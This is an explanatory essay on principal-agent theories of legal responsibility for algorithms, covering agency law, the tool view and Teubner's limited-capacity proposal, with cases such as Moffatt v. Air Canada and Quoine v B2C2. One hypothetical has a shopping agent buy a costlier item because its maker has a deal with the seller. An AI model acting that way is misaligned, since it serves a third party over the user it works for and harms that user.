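# Principal-agent models of responsibility for the acts of algorithms

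## Delegating a task to an algorithm and answering for the result

Principal-agent models of responsibility are legal theories about who answers when an algorithm does something wrong while doing a task a person or firm gave it. They all draw on how the law treats human helpers. A shopkeeper who sends an assistant to buy stock has to honour the purchase, and a haulage firm pays when its driver runs someone over on a delivery. The shopkeeper and the firm are principals, and they answer for their agents, the assistant and the driver. The theories treat an algorithm as an agent, or as if it were one for some purposes.

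Who answers for a task delegated to an algorithm used to be a fairly academic question, because most software only calculated or displayed things. Companies now sell programs that plan a task and carry it out with little supervision. They call such a program an AI agent, though it may not be an agent in the legal sense. Some mistakes are small, such as when a shopping bot paid $31.43 for a dozen eggs, an example mentioned in *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025). Others lead to litigation. In 2022 an Air Canada chatbot wrongly told a customer that a discount was available, and the airline then refused to grant it. Before a Canadian tribunal, the airline argued that it was not liable for information from "one of its agents, servants, or representatives". The tribunal rejected the argument (Desai and Riedl, 2026, *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*). The airline's defence was nearly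 the opposite of agency law, a main purpose of which is to make principals answer for their agents' dealings with outsiders.

### What a lawyer means by an agent

The standard American definition of agency comes from the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006). A Restatement is an orderly account of the common law, the law judges make case by case, and courts consult it although no legislature enacted it. It defines agency as the fiduciary relationship that arises when one person shows assent to having another act on their behalf and under their control, and the other consents to do so.

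The assent can be very informal. DeMott, in *Fiduciary Principles in Agency Law*, explains that the parties generally need no document or contract, and that the label they choose for their relationship does not determine whether it is an agency. "Fiduciary" means that the agent owes the principal loyalty and must put the principal's interests first in everything connected with the job. Control means that the principal can issue new instructions partway through the job and end the agent's authority at any time, even if doing so breaks a contract between them.

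These conditions exclude some people. In *Hollingsworth v. Perry* (2013), the sponsors of a successful California ballot measure wanted to defend it in federal court after state officials declined to. The US Supreme Court held that they were not the state's agents because they owed California no fiduciary duty and took no orders from it.

The relationship deserves such care because it gives the agent the power to change the principal's legal position. DeMott describes the agent as an extension of the principal's legal personality. The principal may have to answer for the agent's acts in two ways.

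An agent binds the principal to a contract with a third party when the agent has actual or apparent authority to make it. Authority is actual when the agent reasonably believes, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants the act. It is apparent when the third party reasonably believes that the agent has authority, and that belief is traceable to the principal's words or conduct. A hotel that presents someone to its suppliers as its purchasing manager may therefore have to pay for an order above a limit it mentioned only to the manager. Desai and Riedl explain why the supplier is protected. If principals could keep the good bargains and disown the bad ones, nobody could rely on an agent, and delegation would lose most of its use. The principal can often seek compensation from the agent afterwards. In an example from Riedl and Desai, an assistant with permission to spend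 $100 on sending a document spends $150 and owes the principal the $50 difference.

The other way concerns harms. A tort is a civil wrong, such as careless injury or defamation, for which the victim can claim damages. Under the American Law Institute's rules, an employer is liable for torts that an employee commits within the scope of employment. This liability is vicarious, meaning that it rests on the employer's relation to the wrongdoer and requires no fault of the employer's own. A café is liable when its waiter carelessly scalds a customer while serving, however well it chose and trained the waiter, but not when the waiter gets into a fight on a day off. Many agents fall outside the rule, because an agent counts as an employee for this purpose only if the principal directs, or is entitled to direct, how the work is done. The rule also requires that the agent has committed a tort, a condition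 that usually gets little attention when the agent is human.

### What an economist means by an agent

Economists use the terms "principal" and "agent" more broadly. *The Economics of Agency* (Arrow, 1984) describes a model in which one individual, the agent, chooses among several actions, and the choice affects the welfare of another, the principal. In the simplest cases, the principal first sets a rule for how the agent's pay will depend on what the principal can later observe. The model becomes interesting when the principal and the agent have different information.

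Arrow distinguishes two forms of the problem. With hidden action, the principal cannot see what the agent does, and cannot infer it from the result because the result also depends on chance. For example, a patient who recovers slowly cannot tell whether the doctor was careless or the illness was hard to treat. With hidden information, the principal may see what the agent does but cannot judge whether it was right, because the agent has observed something the principal has not. Economists use the model to predict how the agent will behave under a given rule, and then to work out which payment or penalty would bring that behaviour closer to what the principal wants.

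In the economic sense of the word, an agent need not represent anybody. CORE Econ's *Asymmetric information*, a chapter of an introductory textbook, includes landlord and tenant among its examples, with the tenant's care of the apartment as the hidden action. A lawyer would not infer from this that the tenant can sign contracts in the landlord's name. The economic and legal senses differ even more in Arrow's treatment of road accidents. The injured person sees the damage but not how carefully the other driver was driving, so Arrow calls the careless driver the agent and the victim the principal, and concedes that this is an odd use of language. If the driver was delivering parcels for an employer, a lawyer would say that the principal is the employer, which has to pay for the damage, rather than the victim.

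People confuse the legal and economic senses of agency largely because the most common pair, employer and employee, fits both. The classic economic definition, by Michael Jensen and William Meckling in 1976, even refers to a service that one person performs on another's behalf. But a legal finding of agency assigns responsibility, whereas the economic model predicts behaviour. How well users will supervise their software and whether they should pay for what it does are therefore separate questions, and an answer to one does not establish the other. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) uses both frameworks but keeps their roles separate, taking from economics an account of where delegation tends to go wrong and from the common law some principles for dealing with it.

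Computer scientists also use "agent" to mean, roughly, a program that perceives its surroundings and acts on them in pursuit of an objective. US federal law has used the term "electronic agent" since Congress passed the E-SIGN Act on electronic signatures in 2000. The term covers a program that someone uses to start or answer a transaction without a person reviewing the step at the time. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie's guide *United States legal accountability for AI agents* (2026), the definition seems broad enough for modern AI agents, and the Act prevents anyone from denying effect to a contract solely because such a program took part in forming it. The Act does not, however, make the program an agent as the American Law Institute defines one.

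### Loose and dense interaction

The legal model assumes that we can tell the principal's acts from the agent's. With software this is sometimes easy. For example, someone might ask a program to book a train to Lyon for under 80 euros. The request and the booking are recorded separately, so if the ticket is for the wrong day, anyone can check which of the two contains the mistake. This interaction is loosely coupled, meaning that the human delegates the task, the algorithm carries it out, and the acts of each remain distinguishable. Beckers and Teubner (2023), in *Responsibility for Algorithmic Misconduct*, describe such cases as two autonomous but interdependent chains of action, and hold that a principal-agent relation arises when delegation creates these chains.

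Suppose a person uses a writing assistant to draft a letter of complaint. The person types half a sentence, the program proposes an ending, the person changes two words of it, and the next proposal builds on the change. The finished letter contains a damaging falsehood that neither contributed alone. Human and algorithm have shaped each other's steps so closely that no one can trace the result to either. Beckers and Teubner illustrate this with a partly fictional version of the Panama Papers investigation, in which journalists and software sort an enormous number of documents together and might accuse a company that had no part in the misconduct. Beckers and Teubner would treat the human and the algorithm as a single collective actor, a hybrid, and spread liability over the network of businesses and people behind it.

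The difference between loose and dense is one of degree, and a person can use the same program both ways in one morning. The person who ordered the train ticket in one sentence may spend the next hour planning the rest of the trip with the program, suggestion by suggestion.

### The responsibility gap

Even where the acts are easy to tell apart, the injured person may have no one to sue. For many kinds of accident, they have to show that someone failed to take due care. But a program can do damage even when the firm that built it tested it properly, the firm that sold it gave fair warnings, and the customer gave it a sensible instruction. Lawyers call this a responsibility gap, meaning that no one is liable for the harm because every human involved took due care.

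Beckers and Teubner illustrate the gap with a lawsuit over an investment computer named K1. The system was supposed to search online sources, estimate the mood of investors and predict US stock futures. It did well in simulations but regularly lost money in real trading, including more than $20 million on a single day in February 2018. The investor, a Hong Kong tycoon, sued the broker for $23 million. Beckers and Teubner argue that if the humans had fulfilled all their duties, current law would give the investor nothing, because no one is liable for mere machine failure.

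The liability gap arises only if a court examines how the people involved chose, tested and supervised the system and finds no carelessness. With losses on this scale, a claimant will look hard for carelessness. Manufacturers also remain liable for defective products. Beckers and Teubner accept this, though they think product liability leaves considerable gaps.

Teubner (2018) distinguishes three risks in *Digital Personhood*. The autonomy risk comes from stand-alone decisions by software, the association risk from close cooperation between people and programs, and the network risk from closely integrated computer systems. The usual example of the network risk is the stock market "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms with very similar programming reinforced one another's moves. Investigators found one human manipulator who had helped to set off the crash, but most of the damage seems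 to have come from the interaction between the algorithms. Principal-agent models offer little help with that kind of harm, because there is no single act of delegation to trace back to a principal. Beckers and Teubner propose a compensation fund that the industry would pay into.

Vicarious liability is difficult to apply to the autonomy risk, even though making a blameless user pay for a program's mistake seems as natural as making a blameless employer pay for an employee's. The employer pays because the employee committed a tort, which requires breaching a duty. This condition goes unnoticed with human agents, but whether a program can have a duty is disputed. A program also has no money, so a principal who pays for its overspending cannot recover the difference from it, as one could from the assistant with the courier bill.

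### A café and its coffee

Suppose a café owner tells an assistant program to keep coffee in stock for up to 500 euros a month. In version A, which is a problem of contract law, the program signs a twelve-month contract at 1,500 euros a month. The seller expects 18,000 euros over the year, but the owner had allowed for 6,000. In version B, which is a problem of tort law, the program publishes a false accusation against a rival supplier, which the owner never asked it to do, and the supplier wants damages.

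The owner is the user, the person or organisation that gives the algorithm a task. The developer is the firm that builds the model or the software around it. The deployer is the firm that offers an algorithm to others or puts it in contact with them. The deployer can also be the user, as Air Canada was with its chatbot.

On the tool view, a program is an instrument, like a telephone, and only people and organisations can act in law. Kleinberger (2011), in a textbook on agency law, writes that a computer program cannot be an agent even when it serves as an intermediary. Beckers and Teubner would instead give such a program limited legal capacity, which would let it bind a principal or breach a duty without owning property or having rights for its own sake. *The Phantom Agent* (2026) defends a position in between. It borrows agency law's rules for attributing conduct to a human principal but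 gives the program no personhood of any kind.

These views differ on four questions. The first is where agency begins and ends, including whether typing an instruction into a program creates an agency at all and how a 500-euro limit affects a contract for 1,500 euros. The second is who the principal is, since the owner set the task but other firms shaped how the program carries it out. (Riedl and Desai imagine a shopping agent that finds an item at $425 and at $450 and buys the more expensive one because the company behind the agent has a deal with the seller.) The third is whether making the principal pay leads to enough care, given that a café owner may be unable to check the program's work or afford the damages. The fourth is whether the model applies at all if the owner and the program drafted the accusation together, line by line.

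## The view that an algorithm is only a tool

People who hold the tool view think a program is no more to blame for what it does than a telephone is when someone uses it to order the wrong coffee. If the café owner's assistant program picks a supplier and signs a contract unsupervised, they would say that the owner legally made the contract through the program. This view requires no new legal category, and most of the courts that have ruled on chatbots and trading programs have reasoned this way. It is hardest to apply when a user is careful but the program does damage anyway.

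### Agency as a relation between two persons

The view's most authoritative defender is Deborah DeMott, the sole Reporter, or lead drafter, of the 2006 Restatement of Agency. In *When Agentic AI Met the Common Law of Agency* (2026), DeMott calls an AI agent "an instrumentality created by its developer and deployed by its user" and denies that it is the legal agent of either. In *A Warning on Agentic AI* (2026), the contract scholar Eliza Mik argues that agency is a consensual relation between two persons, in which the agent is liable for losses it causes to the principal or to outsiders. A program is not a legal person, so it cannot consent or be liable. How independently it works makes no difference, because agency does not require independence.

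Adrian McCullagh of the University of Queensland reaches the same conclusion from British, Australian and American law. According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *McCullagh on Silicon Agents* (2026), McCullagh regards "AI agent" as a technical label for what the software does. The software has no legal personality, so it cannot give legal assent, take on fiduciary duties, hold property or bear responsibility in its own right.

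*AI Agents are not ready* argues that even if a court waived the requirement of consent, the software would still fail as an agent, because it cannot fulfil the duties of loyalty, disclosure, care and obedience that American law imposes on agents. Human agents perform these duties partly because they could lose money in court if they didn't, and that threat does not deter a program.

The argument from consent is stronger than the argument from liability. Mik infers from the agent's liability that an agent must have assets of its own, but many people with no savings work as agents, and their principals are still responsible for what they do. The consent argument, however, rests on the law as it stands. Mik notes that legal personality comes from a legislature's decision, and legislatures have given it to companies, which often act as agents. They could in principle give it to software too.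 DeMott and McCullagh argue that a product's name cannot confer legal personality.

### Rules for contracts between machines

DeMott's position is old. In a comment to the 2006 Restatement, the American Law Institute wrote that computer programs are, at present, instruments of the people who use them. If a program malfunctions, even in a way that neither its designer nor its user anticipated, the legal consequences for the user are the same as with any other faulty instrument.

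American contract law already treated programs as tools. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act is a model statute from 1999 that every US state except New York has enacted. Under its section 14, two parties' programs can form a contract even if no human knew about or reviewed what the programs did. If a grocer's program and a wholesaler's program agree overnight on the sale of 200 crates of oranges, the grocer and the wholesaler have a contract. The Act calls such programs "electronic agents", but in their official comment the drafters describe an electronic agent as a tool of the person who employs it. They hold that person responsible for the results because the tool has no will of its own.

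The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law took a similar view in its Model Law on Automated Contracting (2024), which has legal force only in countries that enact it. Unless the parties agree otherwise, the Model Law attributes an automated system's actions to the person who uses the system for that purpose. However, the other party cannot rely on an action that the user could not reasonably have expected if that party knew or should have known that the user did not expect it.

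Both American texts hedge about the future. The American Law Institute qualified its statement with "at present". The 1999 Act's drafters assumed that programs would stay within preset instructions, but added that courts might need to read the definition differently if programs came to act autonomously rather than just automatically. Companies now advertise their products as autonomous. DeMott's 2026 article considers these products and keeps the rule.

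### What the program knew

DeMott also warns against borrowing from agency law selectively, since its terms get their meaning from detailed rules that belong together. A claimant who calls a program an agent in order to make its user pay may bring in other rules that nobody wanted. (DeMott does see a use for apparent authority where a firm presents a program to outsiders, though Mik thinks that the tool view makes the doctrine unnecessary.)

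Imputed knowledge is one of the agency rules that would apply to algorithms. The law treats a principal as knowing what the agent knows, if the facts matter to the agent's duties. If a hotel's buyer learns that a fish supplier's freezers have failed, the hotel cannot later claim it didn't know. Without this rule, a firm could avoid knowing things by delegating.

A firm that develops or deploys a program might be held responsible as if it knew every material fact that the program had access to, processed or inferred, and perhaps every fact that it could reasonably have inferred. Suppose a landlord uses a program to sort 40,000 emails a month, and one tenant mentions a smell of gas in a complaint about parking. A human clerk would have noticed the mention of gas, but the program files the email under parking. The landlord would still be treated as having known about the gas.

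DeMott sees some advantage in this, because imputing knowledge could "simplify litigation" by reducing claimants' need to find out what went on inside an opaque system. Mik is more doubtful, because the rule developed around knowledge in human heads, whereas a neural network stores what it has learned as numerical weights, from which particular facts are difficult to extract. Mik also questions whether software can know anything at all. Extraction seems less of a problem for documents that a program handles on the job, because a log of the emails it opened may be more reliable than a clerk's memory. But the log would not show whether the program had picked out the sentence about gas as important, which is what we usually mean when we say that the clerk knew.

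The tool view avoids the problem because only people's knowledge counts. The Singapore Court of Appeal took this approach in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with an algorithm. A fault in Quoine's software cut the exchange off from outside prices, and B2C2's program sold ether for bitcoin at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract. Quoine argued that the buyers, for whom its platform had traded automatically, had made a mistake. Such a mistake can undo a contract if the other side knew about it, but nobody at B2C2 was watching when the trades went through.

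Four of the five appeal judges agreed with the trial judge that Quoine was liable, according to Fountain Court's *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020). They examined the state of mind of B2C2's programmer because, as RPC's *Singapore Court of Appeal issues landmark decision in first cryptocurrency related trial* explains, an algorithm of this type works within parameters the programmer set and generally does only what the programmer told it to do. They asked whether the programmer knew, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would ever accept the algorithm's offer, and whether the programmer had acted to take advantage of that. The trial judge had considered only what the programmer knew when writing the software. The appeal judges also counted anything the programmer learned afterwards, up to the time of the contract, according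 to WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal clarifies application of unilateral mistake in algorithmic trading*. They found that B2C2's programmer had no actual knowledge of a mistake. In any case, as Asia Law Network reports, the mistake concerned how the platform worked, which the doctrine of unilateral mistake does not cover.

The approach suits a deterministic algorithm, which always gives the same output for the same input. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* asks whose state of mind should count when the software is less predictable and no human is involved at the moment of contracting. The developers of a general-purpose model never had this trade in mind, and the user may not have looked at the prices. A court could still ask what each of them knew, but it would often find that they knew nothing. In that case, the party that made the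 mistake would usually have to honour the contract.

### Whose words a chatbot produces

Several courts have had to decide whether a company is responsible for false statements by its software. The best-known case concerns a partial refund from Air Canada. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares. It replied that passengers who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page on the same site with the opposite rule. Moffatt paid $1,630.36 for flights between Vancouver and Toronto and applied for the refund, which the airline refused. An airline representative later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

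In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Christopher Rivers of the Civil Resolution Tribunal, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, wrote that the airline was in effect treating the chatbot as "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". These words are Rivers's description of an argument that the airline never explained, though commentators often quote them as the airline's own, as the security expert Bruce Schneier does in *AI and Liability* (2026). Rivers called the argument remarkable. He wrote that the chatbot was just a part of the website, and that it made no difference whether a customer got the information from a chatbot or a fixed page. Air Canada had to pay $812.02, of which $650.88 was damages and the rest interest and fees.

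Rivers did not, however, make the airline liable for every error its chatbot might make. Moffatt's claim was for negligent misrepresentation, which succeeds only if the company failed to take reasonable care. Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care, but had very little evidence to go on because the airline had provided no information about the nature of its chatbot. An airline that could document thorough testing might have won.

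A German appeal court has adopted the tool view more explicitly. A cosmetic clinic used a chatbot to answer questions and book appointments. The chatbot told someone who asked that the two doctors who ran the clinic were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, but neither had that qualification. The clinic argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, that a contractor had built it, and that its source material contained no such claim. On 12 May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm rejected these arguments. The judges called the chatbot a technical means by which the clinic communicated with patients. They held that the clinic had enough control over it, noting that after the complaint the clinic had easily stopped the false answers with a new instruction and a word filter. They left open what should happen when a user provokes a false answer with a leading question. DLA Piper's *The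 emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) treats the decision as consistent with the Canadian one.

Later that month Google lost a similar case over its AI Overviews, the computer-written summaries that appear with its search results. When someone searched for a Munich publisher's name together with the German word for "scam", the overview began with "Yes" and described the publisher as known for dubious business practices. It also falsely linked the publisher to other companies. The article it cited as its first source did not mention the publisher.

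Under German law, operators of ordinary search engines have to act only after someone has told them about an obvious violation, because the engines merely help people find what others have written. Google asked for the same treatment, but the Munich Regional Court I (2026) refused on 28 May. The judges held that the overviews were Google's own content because they had their own wording and structure and, above all, contained claims that were in none of the linked sources. Google had also chosen to offer the system, and only Google had influence over its algorithms. The publisher could not take action against the linked websites, because they had never made the accusations. The judges were concerned that if Google had to remove only obvious violations, the publisher might have no adequate remedy against anyone.

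Google also argued that users know not to trust AI blindly and can check the links. The judges replied that the overview read as a complete answer and contained no warning that it might be unreliable. According to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*, the judges gave little weight to Google's freedom of expression, partly because an algorithm had produced the opinion in the overview, so it did not express any person's conviction. The court prohibited Google from repeating most of the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. The publisher and its subsidiary had asked only for an injunction, so the judges did not have to consider damages. Jacqueline So reported in *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (2026) that Google was set to appeal.

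Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, sees German courts converging on liability for what such systems write, and cites decisions from Frankfurt, Hamburg, Hamm and Munich. But four days after the Munich ruling, a regional court in Berlin, LG Berlin II (2026), rejected a perfume company's claims over AI-generated search results about imitation scents. According to Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), the court reasoned that users understand that such summaries come from other people's websites, and that the search engine merely provides the technical framework. The Berlin case concerned trademarks and unfair competition, which may explain part of the difference. Neither the Munich nor the Berlin court treated the software as an actor in its own right. They disagreed about whether the search engine operator was speaking or passing on what others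 had said, and calling the software a tool does not settle that question.

### "The AI did it"

California has written part of the tool view into statute. Since January 2026, under a law known as AB 316, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue that the system caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still raise other defences, such as evidence that the harm was unforeseeable, that something else caused it, or that another party was at fault. The law therefore stops defendants from shifting the blame to the software, but it does not make them liable without fault, and claimants who had to prove carelessness before the law took effect must still do so.

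The Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer-protection agency, took a similar position in September 2024, when it announced several cases against companies that sold or used AI. Its then chair, Lina Khan, said that existing law had no exemption for AI. One case was against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. The Commission set aside its order against Rytr in December 2025, after reconsidering whether to hold a toolmaker responsible for what its customers might do. There is otherwise little American law on AI agents. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, in *Agentic AI Part II*, considers responsibility for their acts unsettled, although it expects that courts will not treat the agents as independent legal actors.

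### The careful user

Beckers and Teubner object mainly that the tool view leaves the responsibility gap open. If only people act, a court can examine only what people did, and a careful user is not liable when the program causes harm. On the tool view, they argue, only strict liability can help the victims, and it makes users pay for any harm the program causes, even if they were careful.

A rule that looks only at causation could make liability much too broad. If a hospital program recommends the right drug and the patient then suffers a rare side effect, the hospital would have to pay, just as if the program had recommended the wrong drug. To tell these cases apart, a court has to judge the recommendation itself. Beckers and Teubner think courts should judge an algorithm's conduct in this way, but on the tool view an algorithm has no conduct to judge.

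Schneier notes that a company that hires people to write its summaries is liable for their inaccuracies. If it could escape that liability by switching to software, it would have a reason to replace its writers even when the software was worse. Schneier concludes that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them.

Defenders of the tool view can reply that much of the law applies whether or not anyone was careless. Contracts bind careful people too, and the electronic-transactions rules extend this to contracts that programs make. German courts can order someone to stop spreading a falsehood without finding fault. Schneier's company would therefore remain bound by its software's contracts, and a German court could order it to stop repeating its software's false statements. The gap mainly concerns compensation for harm outside contracts, which is narrower than "liable for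 nothing", though it includes most accidents.

Even if an algorithm is only a tool, the care that the law demands can rise with the risk. If everyone knows that a type of program invents facts, it may be careless to let one talk to the public unchecked. The Hamm judges added that the clinic would have lost even under a test that depended on its own duties of care. Patients would obviously ask about the doctors' qualifications, it was foreseeable that the chatbot might invent an answer, and the fix was easy. *Acting with AI* (2026) lists control, authorization, reliance, foreseeability and deviation from an assigned task as matters that tort law already considers, without claiming that AI systems are agents in the full moral or legal sense.

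This reply does not cover errors that even careful people could not foresee. A court that finds carelessness whenever a program goes wrong is imposing strict liability without admitting it. *Moffatt* comes fairly close to that, because Rivers inferred a lack of care mostly from the wrong answer and the airline's failure to justify it.

A better reply is that strict liability does not have to cover everything. Legislatures have often imposed it on particular activities, such as flying aircraft or keeping dangerous animals, and they could do the same for particular uses of software. McCullagh accepts that existing law leaves a gap when a hacker takes over an AI system and uses it to cause harm. The developer or deployer is ordinarily liable only if its own conduct contributed to the risk, for example through poor security, and the hacker's crime makes causation harder to prove. McCullagh suggests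 that legislatures consider strict liability or compulsory insurance for these victims. (Product liability, which in the EU now extends to software, covers some of them already.)

I find no decisive answer in this reply to the hospital example, however.

A legislature that wanted hospitals to pay for harm caused by bad recommendations, but not by bad luck, would still have to define a bad recommendation. It could set a standard for the product as a whole, such as a maximum error rate, and continue to treat the software as a tool. But a product can meet that standard and still get one patient's case badly wrong, and Beckers and Teubner's objection holds in that case.

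### The café on the tool view

In version A, the program signs a twelve-month coffee contract at 1,500 euros a month, although the owner allowed only 500. On the tool view, the owner made this contract and owes the seller 18,000 euros over the year. The limit was a setting on the owner's equipment, and the seller could not see it.

Here the tool view can be harsher on the owner than agency law. If a human assistant had signed the contract, the owner could argue that the assistant had no authority to sign it and that nothing had led the seller to think otherwise. The owner cannot argue this about a tool, because a tool has no authority to exceed, and would have to rely on the rules about mistakes and surprises. Under the UN Model Law, the seller could not enforce the contract if the owner could not reasonably have expected it and the seller knew, or should have known, that the owner did not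 expect it. A seller who had supplied the café for years at 400 euros a month might well have wondered about the new order, but a new seller probably would not, since plenty of cafés spend 1,500 euros a month on coffee. In that case, the owner could only try to recover the money from the firm that supplied the program.

In version B, the program publishes a false accusation against a rival supplier. A court that followed the Hamm ruling would probably order the café owner to remove the accusation and not repeat it. Hamm fits the case better than Munich because the café owner, like the clinic, uses a program built by someone else but can restrict what the program does.

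Whether the supplier also gets damages may depend on how careful the owner was. In Germany, for instance, damages for such a statement generally require fault. A judge might ask why a program for buying coffee was able to publish anything. If the owner had connected it to the café's social media account without considering the risk, the supplier would have a good case. If the program had itself found a review site and opened an account there, carelessness would be much harder to prove, and the supplier might have to bear the loss. If a human employee had posted the same accusation in the course of buying coffee, the American rule on employers would make the café pay, however carefully the owner had chosen and supervised that employee.

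## The view that an algorithm can be an agent with limited legal capacity

Gunther Teubner, a German scholar of private law and legal sociology, has proposed a way to make the café liable for its program's wrongs as it would be for an employee's. The law would give the program limited legal capacity, so it could do a few things that only persons can do in law today, mainly make a contract for someone else and breach a duty.

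Teubner (2018), in *Digitale Rechtssubjekte?*, argued for giving each kind of algorithm a status fitted to its role instead of full legal personhood. Anna Beckers and Teubner worked out the liability rules in *Three liability regimes for artificial intelligence* (2021) and in their 2023 article. One of the three regimes, principal-agent liability, covers algorithms that carry out a delegated task on their own. The German edition of the book, *Digitale Aktanten, Hybride, Schwärme* (2024), is heavily revised and adds a discussion of ChatGPT.

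### Two chains of action

Beckers and Teubner start from what people expect of software when they discuss its legal status, whereas other arguments often start from its technical abilities. They think that the same algorithm can be an instrument in one setting and an actor in another, depending on how people deal with it, and that a court cannot tell which it is from the source code alone.

When the café owner phones a supplier, the owner has already decided everything that the telephone transmits, so there is only one chain of decisions. With the assistant program there are two. The owner decides to delegate the buying, sets the limit and perhaps reads a monthly report. The program, not the owner, compares offers, picks a supplier and agrees on terms. The chains still depend on each other, because the program works towards the owner's goal and the owner gets the coffee and the bill. According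 to Beckers and Teubner, this makes the owner a principal and the program an agent. They conclude that the law must treat the program as an actor, because such a relation needs an actor at each end.

Put this way, the argument seems to assume its conclusion, because a defender of the tool view can agree that the program makes choices the owner never made and still deny that this makes it an actor. Beckers and Teubner have a better argument, based on risk. If a boiler bursts, a court need only ask whether the boiler caused the damage. But a helper can do harm by deciding badly even though nothing has broken, so a court has to say which decisions were wrong. The tool view had trouble with the hospital program because it gave a court no way to ask whether a drug recommendation was wrong. A court can ask this if it treats the program as an actor.

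This view does not require the program to have a mind. In his lecture *Rights of Non-humans?*, Teubner (2007) disagreed with the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who attributed action only to humans and social systems. Teubner saw no compelling reason for that limit and wrote that people already treat other non-humans as persons. Companies have no minds either, yet people readily say that a company broke its promise. DeMott is still right that a product's name cannot confer legal personality, and popular habits of speech cannot confer it either. Beckers and Teubner accept that the law decides by its own criteria, but they want its decisions to fit how people actually use the software.

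### A servant's status

An algorithm that works as a helper needs only the legal powers that a helper uses. In the German edition, Beckers and Teubner identify three situations in which it needs them. The algorithm may make a contract for its principal, carry out a contract the principal has already made, or harm an outsider. To make contracts, it needs the power to bind the principal. In the other two situations, it needs the capacity to breach a duty, because otherwise the principal would have no wrong to answer for. It does not need a bank account, since the principal pays. Beckers and Teubner would consider full personhood only for algorithms that pursued their own interests, which they regard as a possible future development.

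The law professor Jan-Erik Schirmer defends much the same status under its German name, *Teilrechtsfähigkeit*, or partial legal capacity. German law already gives it to companies that are still being set up. Such a company can buy things and hire people as far as its formation requires, but it cannot yet do anything that depends on registration. In *Teilrechtsfähigkeit for Autonomous Systems*, Schirmer prefers this to full personality because of what he calls the "humanization trap". Once something is legally a person, anyone who wants to deny it a right has to justify the denial, and someone would soon have to explain why a trading algorithm lacks constitutional rights or worker protection. With partial capacity, whoever wants to add a right has to show that the algorithm's job requires it. Schirmer presents partial capacity as a way to gain time and does not claim that it is the best possible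 solution.

Partial legal status has precedents. Gruber (2014), in *Legal Subjects and Partial Legal Subjects in Electronic Commerce*, points out that legal capacity developed gradually, through intermediate stages, and that the law has many kinds of partial legal subject.

Roman slaves were not legal persons, but they could make contracts that bound their masters. In *Artificial Agents*, the philosopher Samir Chopra and the lawyer Laurence White use this example and conclude that software could do the same for its operator without becoming a person. They add that in English and American law, a child who cannot make a contract alone can still make one on behalf of an adult, and that agency does not require a contract between principal and agent, only that the principal is willing to be bound.

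That last claim goes too far for American law, because the American Law Institute's definition also requires the agent's consent, which software cannot give. Chopra and White themselves concede that an agent must be of sound mind, meaning that it understands the nature of what it is doing, and that courts would have to adapt this rule for software.

On contracts, Chopra and White differ from Beckers and Teubner mostly in vocabulary. Chopra and White say that the software binds its operator without being a person, while Beckers and Teubner call the power to do so a limited form of personhood. But Chopra and White were trying to explain contracts, and the German proposal also covers accidents and other wrongs, where most of the responsibility gap lies.

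### The conditions for making the principal pay

Beckers and Teubner set five conditions for principal-agent liability:

1. A person or organisation delegates a task to an algorithm.
2. The task requires the algorithm to make autonomous decisions.
3. The algorithm acts wrongfully in a way that a programmer could not foresee or explain.
4. The act breaches a duty of care in contract or tort.
5. The claimant can prove that the act caused the damage.

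Delegation separates these cases from dense interaction, for which they propose enterprise liability. The autonomy condition excludes software that only follows fixed steps. Teubner suggests decision under uncertainty as the test, though exactly where to draw that line is a difficult question.

The condition about programmers, that they could not have foreseen the error, is the oddest of the five. It seems designed for cases where no human is at fault, since a programmer who could have foreseen the error may have been careless, and the victim could then sue over that. Beckers and Teubner presumably mean the particular error, but their wording could also cover a general tendency to err. Anyone who builds a chatbot knows that it will sometimes invent facts, though not which ones. If knowing this is enough, the condition excludes many of the errors that language models make, and a user could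 escape liability by showing that the problem was well known. An employer has no comparable defence, since a haulage firm could not escape liability for a tired driver's accident by showing that drivers are known to get tired.

If a claimant meets all five conditions, the user alone is liable as principal. The claimant can still sue the manufacturer under product liability law, and other writers would make manufacturers principals too. The user is liable even if it took care, so the proposal is stricter than German law on human employees, which lets an employer avoid liability in tort by proving that it chose and supervised the employee carefully.

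The claimant can also recover more than under many strict-liability rules, which often cover only injuries and damaged property. Beckers and Teubner would apply the ordinary rules of contract and tort, which allow claims for purely financial losses in some cases. A defamed coffee supplier, whose main loss is probably customers, could therefore be fully compensated under their approach but receive almost nothing under those strict-liability rules.

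### The lawsuit over K1

Beckers and Teubner apply these conditions to K1, the investment computer that lost more than $20 million in a day. They consider a claim by the investor, Samathur Li, against the broker, Raffaele Costa. A court would first ask whether Costa had breached his own duties. If Li could not prove that, current law would give him nothing. Under their regime, the court would then ask whether K1 had done something wrong. They say it had, because its stop-loss order (an order to sell at a preset level to limit losses when prices fall) was an unlawful decision. Costa would be liable for K1's breach because he owed Li proper management of the portfolio and had delegated that duty to K1.

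They do not think the alternatives would help. Costa had not breached any obligation under product liability law, and strict liability would make a broker pay for every loss, although even good investment decisions often lose money.

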